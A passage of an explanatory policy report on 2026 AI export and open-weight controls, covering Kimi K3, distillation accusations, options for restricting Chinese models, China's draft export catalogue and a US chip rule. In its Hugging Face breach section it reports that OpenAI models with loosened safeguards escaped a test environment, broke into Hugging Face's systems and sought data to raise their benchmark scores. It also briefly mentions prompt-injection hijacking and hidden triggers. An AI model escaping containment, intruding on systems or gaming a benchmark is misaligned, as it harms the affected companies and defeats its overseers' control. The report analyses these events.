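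Lutnick used export law because it gave him immediate power to compel compliance. He had no comparable power to delay a release within the United States, where reviews of new models were voluntary. Anthropic itself wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export restrictions on models may sometimes be justified, asked Congress to pass a law on testing and approving models. Such a law could let officials hold back a model until they had examined it, without requiring its eventual users to prove their nationality.

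## July to September 2026: Kimi K3 and Chinese open weights in America

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the Chinese company Moonshot opened access to a new model, Kimi K3, and on 27 July it published the weights. Lutnick had been able to shut off Fable 5 in one evening because Anthropic and its cloud partners ran every copy. Once K3's weights were public, nobody had that control over it. Officials who wanted to limit K3 could act against Moonshot, which had already released the weights, or against the Americans who hosted and used the model.

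### How good the model was

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Most of them belong to small sub-networks called experts. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so producing a token takes only about 104 billion weights. This reduces the computation needed for each reply, but the whole model still has to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

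*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own description of the model, compares it with the closed American models of the time and with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model from June.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
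| Long programming tasks (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 | Not given |
| Legal research (Legal Research Bench) | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 43.8 | 31.3 |

Moonshot listed nine coding tests, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on seven and Fable 5 on three. Moonshot chose the tests, wrote one of them, and ran K3 with its own coding software on several, so small differences mean little. But some of the scores come from outside testers, and they broadly agree. The firm Artificial Analysis rated the models on office work, with scores of 1747 for Fable 5, 1686 for K3 and 1593 for Opus 4.8. If the ratings work like those in chess, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 59% of the time.

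Fable 5's safeguards also lowered its scores. On SWE-Marathon, they passed 35% of the tasks to a weaker model. Of the 80 tasks in Moonshot's own coding test, some of which involve security, Fable 5 handed over 13 and refused one, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. A rival's test is a poor measure of this, but it gives some idea of how often a programmer doing legitimate security work might trigger the American filters.

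K3 was much weaker than the leading American models at attacking computers. In the joint British and American tests in July, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated company network, while the best American models, tested without their outer safeguards, reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

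### Copying it and running it

At four bits each, 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A connection that carries one gigabit a second can move them in about three and a half hours:

1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 12,480 seconds

Downloading Kimi K3 over a 100-megabit home connection would take about a day and a half, and the model fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. In its 2025 rule on weights, BIS treated six months as a dangerously short time to copy a model out of a data centre.

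Kimi K3's main download page is on Hugging Face, an American company that runs the largest public collection of AI models. A court could order Hugging Face to remove it, but people could still copy the files from one another. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a guide to running the model, also links to a version adapted for Huawei's Ascend chips, which is hosted on the Chinese site ModelScope.

Running K3 takes far more equipment than storing it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model barely fits on a machine with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. The day after K3's release, Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out chips, got it running on 32 of the even older H100s for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use.

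A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group can afford this. But at the $15 per million output tokens that most hosts charged on release day, $64 buys more than four million tokens. Renting the chips therefore makes sense mainly for organisations that use the model heavily or do not want their data to leave their own machines. Most other users will probably go through a host, and American law can bind hosts in the United States.

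Moonshot also has some control over the hosts. The licence for its earlier model, K2, required companies with very large products to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would need an agreement, but a hospital that runs the model for its own staff would not.

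### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned chips and an American model's answers to build K3. In a post quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had distilled the American model, Fable 5, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

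If Moonshot did buy the servers, somebody probably broke the export rules. Using chips in Thailand over the internet was less clearly illegal at the time. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act had complained that BIS lacked the authority to require a licence for such use, and BIS did not issue its own rule on remote access until November.

The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed. The public could use it from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of possible access. It must have done most of K3's training before then, and could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages. Those stages still matter, because that is when developers usually train a model to use tools and work through long tasks. If Kratsios is right, Lutnick's order may also have hindered Moonshot for 18 days, although none of the public explanations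 for the order mentioned distillation.

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment on the accusations, but Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's boss disagreed with Kratsios. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that month. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claim, and some credited K3's technical innovations. Moonshot attributes an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over K2 to its new design.

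The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven scores support Kratsios's claim. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers might learn programming and office work without learning to write exploits. K3 fits that description, but so would a model whose developer had spent little effort on exploits, so the scores are weak evidence of distillation. They are also hard to compare, because Moonshot itself reported most of the good ones, while the bad ones come from government tests.

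On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had not accused Alibaba in February. The newsletter Interconnected had suggested in June that distillation was a shortcut for companies without the user data that Alibaba has. If the agencies are right, companies with plenty of user data also find the output of American models useful.

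Even if every accusation against Moonshot is true, proving it would not remove K3 from the servers that already have it. The remedy is to guard chips and accounts better before the next model.

### Who uses Chinese models in the United States

There seems to be no reliable public count of the Americans who use Chinese open-weight models. A large share of OpenRouter's traffic goes to these models, but that traffic comes from developers around the world, not just Americans. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the models' growing use outside China was worrying Washington.

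There is better evidence that American companies supply Chinese open-weight models. On the day Moonshot published the weights, OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. NVIDIA, whose chips Moonshot is accused of obtaining illegally, offers K3 to developers as a trial service. Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its B300 servers, and the American cloud company Lambda publishes instructions for running the model on 16 chips.

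Programmers may use a Chinese model without having chosen one. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy. Some companies have chosen Chinese models deliberately. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

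Cheap models do not always save money, because a weaker model may need more attempts. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists cost among the areas where DeepSeek's models lagged American ones. In AISI's later comparison of prices for a long hacking test, the Chinese models were cheaper, so whether a Chinese model saves money depends on the task and the model.

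Some users have reasons to prefer an open model even if an American provider cuts its prices. A law firm can run an open model on its own machines and keep its clients' documents there. A manufacturer can retrain the model on its own records. After June, businesses also had reason to want a model that nobody could withdraw, because companies that had built their software around Fable 5 had lost it for 18 days. A company with a copy of K3 will still have it if Moonshot closes.

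### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that used two flaws in the company's processing software to run code on one of its machines. The intruder then took control of that machine, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an AI agent system that performed many thousands of actions.

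Hugging Face wanted to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the agents had done. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the analysis required sending real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which it said let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

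The company said it also preferred a model of its own because the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need one. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it published this account on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) adds that the models had escaped the test environment and were looking for information that would raise their scores on a cybersecurity benchmark.

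An American company had therefore used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) treats the case as a sign of how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who said that the case showed the value of China's open approach.

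The case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model without a provider's filters, but weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese. Hugging Face did not report whether it had tried an American open-weight model, and as the main distributor of open models it has an interest in their reputation. But CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it was released in June, so an American substitute would probably have been worse.

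American providers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance to use less restricted versions of their models, as Anthropic does with Mythos. That would not help a small company that has no approval when somebody breaks in, or one that cannot let its credentials leave its own systems.

One of CAISI's concerns about GLM-5.2 was that it would handle attack code. The weak safeguards that let a victim use the model to understand an exploit also let a criminal use it to write one.

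### The security case for limits

Just Security's essay sets out the case for limiting Chinese models. The essay acknowledges that a company can run open weights entirely on American hardware, so that no data goes to China. But the weights may still contain flaws that users don't know about. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CAISI found some Chinese models unusually easy to hijack with instructions hidden in a document or web page.

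CrowdStrike's result does not show that anyone planted the flaw. A model that has learned to treat certain subjects differently might accidentally write worse code when those subjects come up. The result also concerns DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than the other open Chinese models it had tested. A company deciding whether to use K3 would learn more from tests of K3 than from tests of DeepSeek-R1.

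Still, nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and confirm that they contain no hidden trigger. Testers can only try inputs, and a trigger might be a phrase they never think of. The Just Security article therefore calls for the government to test Chinese models regularly and publish the results. It estimates that $60 million a year could pay for a well-equipped CAISI, which would run these tests as part of its work. According to its documentation, Microsoft has not evaluated the models it hosts but does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves customers to assess their safety.

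Dependence on Chinese models is a slower problem. A downloaded copy of K3 will keep working, but Moonshot does not have to publish K4, and it has already made its licence stricter once. If American companies build their products on free Chinese models, American developers of open models may lose the customers they need to stay in business. Chinese models also repeat official Chinese positions, for instance on the Tiananmen Square massacre. This bias matters a good deal in a search engine but hardly at all in a program that sorts security logs.

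The last argument for restriction is that anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This is the most serious of the worries, but it applies to American open weights as well. It is also a poor reason to restrict Americans, because hackers in other countries would keep the model while their American victims lost access to it.

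### What each limit would do

By 20 July the administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Several measures short of a ban could also limit Chinese models, and they would apply to different people.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it would stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
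| Entity List entry | Anyone sending Moonshot items under American export rules | Legal sales of chips, equipment and private technology to Moonshot | Downloading, hosting and using K3 |
| Financial sanctions | Americans who deal with Moonshot, and foreign banks that fear penalties | Payments to Moonshot and licence agreements with it | Copies that need no agreement |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies, and contractors if the ban covers them | Official use | Private use |
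| Ban on hosting | American cloud and software companies | K3 as a service on American servers | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that sell access | Hosting by companies that cannot bear the risk | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Ban on use | Everyone in the United States | Open use by businesses that obey the law | Secret use, and all use abroad |

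The Commerce Department has already tried the first measure on another Chinese developer, Zhipu, which it put on the Entity List in January 2025. Seventeen months later the company, by then called Z.ai, published GLM-5.2. Hugging Face could lawfully download the model because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. The entry may have made the model slower or more expensive to train, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

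Listing Moonshot would not necessarily stop Americans from improving its models either. Moonshot published a program that speeds up part of K3's computation, and an independent programmer rewrote it to run faster on Nvidia's H100 chips and published the result. vLLM's developers improved it again within a day. The EAR generally does not cover published software, so such cooperation could continue after a listing.

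Sanctions would go further. In the summer Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose them on Chinese companies that distil American models. Large American hosts need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3, so a sanction that forbade such agreements would keep the model off the biggest cloud services unless those services broke the licence. Smaller hosts and companies that run their own copies would not need to deal with Moonshot. The emergency powers behind most sanctions also exclude "informational materials". A user who had downloaded free weights could argue that this exclusion protected the download. Legion LegalTech made a similar argument about Fable 5.

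A procurement ban is the easiest measure to justify, since a government can choose its own suppliers. Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state employees' official devices in January 2025, and other states followed. But it is hard to decide where official use ends. Code that a start-up writes with a Chinese model today may end up in a defence contractor's product next year, according to an article in Just Security. A ban that covered all such code would affect much of the software industry.

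The Commerce Department could restrict hosting under its authority over information technology from foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used that authority to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, saying that Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of products: certain internet-connected car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian control.

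The comparison with Kaspersky fits Moonshot's own service, which receives its customers' prompts, but it fits the weights less well. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and gets constant updates from its maker, while a copy of K3 on a disconnected server in Virginia exchanges no data with Beijing. Any danger would have to come from the weights themselves, and the government would need test results to show it.

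A ban on Chinese models as a category would also have to define a Chinese model. The definition would have to settle whether it covers a version of K3 that an American company has retrained for months on its own data, or a new model trained on K3's answers. BIS had a similar problem with altered open models in its 2025 rule, and drew the line by the amount of extra computing used to alter them. Whatever line the department chose, companies that had built products on Chinese weights would have to document where every model came from.

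A ban on hosting might make misuse harder to detect. An American host can watch for attacks and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 hackers, but nobody monitors a copy on a private machine. Users who left American hosts would go to foreign ones, run their own copies, or switch to another model. Those misusing the model would be the least likely to switch.

Making hosts liable for harm would leave K3 available if they could make it safe enough. Some might add filters and test the model properly, but others would drop it because they could not estimate the damages. Victims would also struggle to prove which model had harmed them. Hugging Face had the full log of the attack on it and still could not tell which model had carried it out until OpenAI came forward.

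Only a ban on use would have kept Hugging Face from running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Such a ban would go further than the encryption controls of the 1990s, which let Americans use any encryption program inside the country. It would also be harder to defend under the Constitution than an export rule, because it would forbid Americans to have a file that the rest of the world could download.

An industry letter opposing broad limits on open-weight models appeared on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. Just Security's author complains that the letter does not mention China. The omission let its supporters defend open models in general without defending Moonshot. But a general ban would also hit American developers who publish weights, and would remove the obvious replacements for Chinese models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models,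 took the same side as the letter in an interview with Axios, saying that excellent open-source models "should be used".

An article in Just Security calls for tougher action against Chinese developers but predicts that a rushed ban on their models would fail, because nobody can recall the weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. It proposes starting with tests, turning the results into voluntary standards, and later using those to justify narrower restrictions. This order seems sensible, but it would be slow given that a new Chinese model appears every few weeks.

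### What Washington had adopted by December

No federal ban on hosting or using Chinese open-weight models appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, which develops such models, and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

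In November BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, but not Moonshot. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips, but did not state that any had done so (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the seven, Apex, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026).

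That month The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that Chinese developers were in serious trouble because the US government was restricting their access to chips and American labs were cracking down on distillation. Both efforts targeted the next Chinese model and left Americans free to go on using K3.

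## October to December 2026: China's draft controls and the US rule on remote computing

By the autumn of 2026, neither the Chinese nor the US government could take back the copies of Kimi K3 that people had downloaded, and both wrote new rules for things they could still control. China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export certain AI technologies, including the largest models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for advanced chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies.

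### Registration in China

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The proposal appeared in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, and the public could comment until 15 November.

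The additions are only a draft, but the ministries also introduced an interim rule that took effect at once: until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register on a MOFCOM website. The rule covers selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control of it. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The exporter must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is listed.

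The announcement does not require companies to wait for permission after registering, but some English-language coverage obscured this. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the news as state approval. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, the companies had completed registration, then published models and licensed them for use abroad. This took no more than six days. As *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models.

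The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so companies presumably still have to register.

### Which models the draft would restrict

The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. For large models, the draft uses three tests: more than 10^26 operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), and a place among the world's top ten models.

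Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, well over the size limit, but its training probably fell short of the threshold of 10^26 operations. Because K3 uses only about 104 billion weights for each token, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not enough to close the gap. K3 was very likely among the top ten models when it came out, since it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on most of the tests Moonshot reported.

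How the tests combine therefore matters. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report in a Chinese business magazine, summarises the draft as restricting models with more than 2 trillion parameters. On that reading, size alone is enough, and a new model built like K3 would need a licence. If a model had to meet all three tests, one built like K3 probably would not need a licence.

DeepSeek-V3 is a clearer case, because it would pass none of the three tests. It has 671 billion weights, DeepSeek trained it with about a thirtieth of the operations the first test requires, and by late 2026 many newer models were better.

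The ranking test is the hardest to apply. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June, but several closed American models were ahead of it. A ranking that counted every version of every company's model might leave GLM-5.2 outside the top ten, while a ranking with one model per company might include it. A model can also drop in the ranking when a rival releases something better, so a company could need a licence in March and not in May. The size test is stable but easy to avoid, because a developer can stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights.

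Two other entries concern what an AI system can do. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a published Q&A, the ministry's spokesperson said the government would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require companies to get a licence to export AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use such technology against infrastructure, defence companies and government systems.

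These entries raise the same problem that Anthropic had with its filters in June, because a general-purpose model that can repair a flaw can also exploit it. Ordinary models will be unaffected if the ministries apply the entries only to specialised hacking tools. But if they apply the prohibition to any model that can exploit flaws, Chinese developers could not lawfully publish their best programming models.

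### What counts as an export

The spokesperson's test for whether a company is exporting a restricted model is whether the technology moves from inside China to outside.

| How a company supplies a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | Not an export of the model |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
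| By installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | An export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| By installing it on somebody else's servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| By publishing the weights | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Already published before the export | Outside the catalogue |

This is almost the reverse of Lutnick's June order, which forbade foreigners even to use a model on an American server, and much closer to the advice BIS had given cloud companies since 2009. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported that the proposals cover deployment abroad and exclude APIs. Chinese providers therefore do not have to check their users' nationality.

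The approach leaves security risks. If a model can write malicious code, a criminal abroad can request that code through the API, and the draft would not count this as an export of the model. A foreign company could also distil the model by training its own model on the answers.

The draft controls should have little effect on Chinese companies that sell access to models running on their own servers. Yuyuan Tantian told these companies that they "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). But if a bank in Frankfurt wanted to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own machines, its supplier would need a licence.

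### What happens to the next open model

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people had speculated that Beijing would eventually stop companies from publishing weights. In August 2026, Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government had not decided how to balance openness against control. In a speech that July, Chinese leader Xi Jinping had called for open source but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese developers at a Shanghai conference the same month reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The press, however, was already reporting that export restrictions were under consideration.

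The draft favours openness for now. Technology already made public through open source or academic papers stays outside the catalogue, so the ministries are not trying to control copies of K3 or GLM-5.2. A company that publishes a new restricted model would get an automatic licence. The ministry said such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company files, according to Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Z.ai put the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, online while the draft was open for comment, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported.

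But officials can stop granting the licence automatically. The Chinese draft requires a developer to apply to the ministry before it publishes a restricted model, which is the last point at which a government can keep the weights from spreading. If Beijing decided that the next Kimi model was too useful to foreign armies, it would already have a procedure to block publication. BIS's 2025 rule on weights did not cover publication, so an American developer would not have needed permission.

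The procedure suits private sales better than publication. The registration form has fields for the recipient, the country and the expected price, but a company that posts a free file on Hugging Face does not know who will download it. A company could also avoid the stricter licences for supplying a model to a foreign cloud provider by publishing the weights first, which would take the model out of the catalogue. BIS's 2025 rule had the same gap. The Chinese ministries could prevent this by refusing the automatic licence, which BIS could not have done under its own rule.

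The draft changes nothing for Americans who already run a Chinese model. Those who expect a better free model every few months would have more to lose, because new releases now depend on Chinese government policy as well as on what Moonshot and Z.ai want to do. Large American cloud companies could be affected first, because Moonshot's K3 licence already requires them to sign a separate agreement. For a model Moonshot had not yet published, such an agreement could be an export that needs an ordinary export licence.

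The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities matter especially to American security teams, since Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in. If Chinese developers remove the ability to help with such investigations from their open models to avoid violating the prohibition, companies in Hugging Face's position will have fewer good alternatives.

The ministry also promised to make it easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization to export technology to each other for joint projects and training. Asia Society counted 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. If automatic licences ever became scarcer, American companies would probably not have priority.

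### Points of control after publication

Joe Khawam's September essay in Lawfare, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), starts from the June order. Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that many people need and only a few suppliers can provide.

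Such a control works poorly on the file itself and better before publication or on the equipment. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a large model, and until it publishes the weights, officials know whom to ask for a delay. After publication, anyone who wants to offer the model to millions of people still needs a data centre. Only a handful of companies supply the chips for either purpose, and most of the best chips are American designs.

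It does not follow from this argument that chip controls will make existing models safer. Limiting computing can slow the development of the next model and restrict how widely people use the current one, but it does little to stop a small group that needs only one copy.

### The American rule of 19 November

BIS's November rule works by controlling chips. It addresses a gap in the old rules, which did not clearly cover Chinese companies that used advanced chips in other countries, as Moonshot allegedly did in Thailand.

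Section 744.24 of the EAR now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers after receiving the chips, and BIS does not exempt foreign-made equipment that contains only a small share of American parts.

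BIS put the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s before it reaches the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that are linked to share work, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

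Data centres already providing more than this had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

The requirement applies when chips are exported or transferred abroad, so it seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents its chips to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed, would cover this kind of rental directly.

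BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Qualifying buyers and users are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, but the exporter has to report these sales.

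Under this exclusion, Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without the new country licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exclusion is part of the rule on the five countries, so Microsoft would apparently still need a licence if it planned to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies.

### Training a model, serving it and keeping a copy

BIS said it aimed to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, and the threshold suits that aim fairly well. The examples below assume that each H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, and that one working copy of K3 needs 32 H100s, as it did in Hyperstack's test.

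| Activity | What about 760 H100s could do | How far the rule limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^26 operations | Finish in more than ten years | Severely, for a Chinese company that relies on rented chips abroad |
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 | Finish in about four months | Hardly at all |
| Serving K3 to the public | Run 23 copies at once | Partly, if the company needs many more copies |
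| Running K3 privately | Run one copy on 32 of the chips | Not at all |

The second row shows a weakness in the rule. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open models when it came out in December 2024, and a company could train a similar model without reaching the threshold. Training methods have improved since, so the same amount of computing should now produce a better model. But developers also run many experiments before the final training run and need chips for reinforcement learning, so a company limited to 760 H100s would struggle to keep up with one that has 20,000.

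Serving a model is easier to split across data centres than training it. During training, the chips have to exchange results constantly, so a developer wants them in one place or on very fast connections. Copies of a finished model do not need to communicate. A Chinese company could run 20 copies in Jakarta and 20 in Dubai with a different operator. If the two centres were not linked, each could stay below the threshold. This would be less convenient than using one large data centre and might cost more, but the company could still serve customers abroad.

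The rule has little effect on anyone who runs a published model privately. It doesn't cover a criminal group in Europe that rents 32 H100s, because the group isn't headquartered in China and would be far below the threshold even if it were. An American hospital that runs K3 for its staff can also continue. The rule therefore spares American users most of the burden that the June order imposed, but it does nothing about the misuse of models that are already public.

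Chinese companies can also get computing power elsewhere, including from Huawei's chips. Asia Society said that China's shortage of computing power is a real constraint, but that Chinese developers have found ways to work around it.

### Enforcement and the cost to industry

BIS is relying on chip sellers and data centres to identify their customers. They have to look through layers of ownership, as Anthropic did when it barred Chinese-owned companies, and a customer can conceal its identity by using an intermediary. The exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, although under the EAR this includes awareness that the use is highly probable.

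Still, a large cluster is easier to find than a chatbot account. It takes up a building, uses a lot of electricity and needs maintenance. Its operator usually wants to buy more American chips later, so the threat of being cut off gives even a foreign operator a reason to check its customers. BIS has fewer of these advantages with a small cluster.

Some chips have still been diverted. Johnson relays reports that Megaspeed, one of the companies BIS put on the Entity List in November, was involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia's chips, some of which may have ended up in China. If the reports are right, Megaspeed bought many chips before BIS acted against it.

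The government has also weakened its own case by allowing direct sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule that let companies apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called that policy "strategically incoherent". He argued that officials would block most sales if they applied the conditions faithfully, and would fail to address the security risks if they applied them loosely. A Chinese company that can buy H200s under a licence has less need to rent them in Malaysia. Restricting the rental strictly while approving the purchase also makes little sense, although BIS could reply that it examines each purchase before the chips are shipped.

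The main burden on industry is uncertainty. Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to review their contracts, customer checks and risk of penalties. A company with several linked sites may have to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would make it harder to move work to sites with spare capacity. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators may therefore face questions about contracts they signed when they thought renting was allowed.

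The rule also burdens chip manufacturers. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore subject to strict controls, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The rule narrows the ways manufacturers can show this for chips from designers BIS has not approved, so it also burdens companies that are not involved in renting chips to Chinese AI developers.

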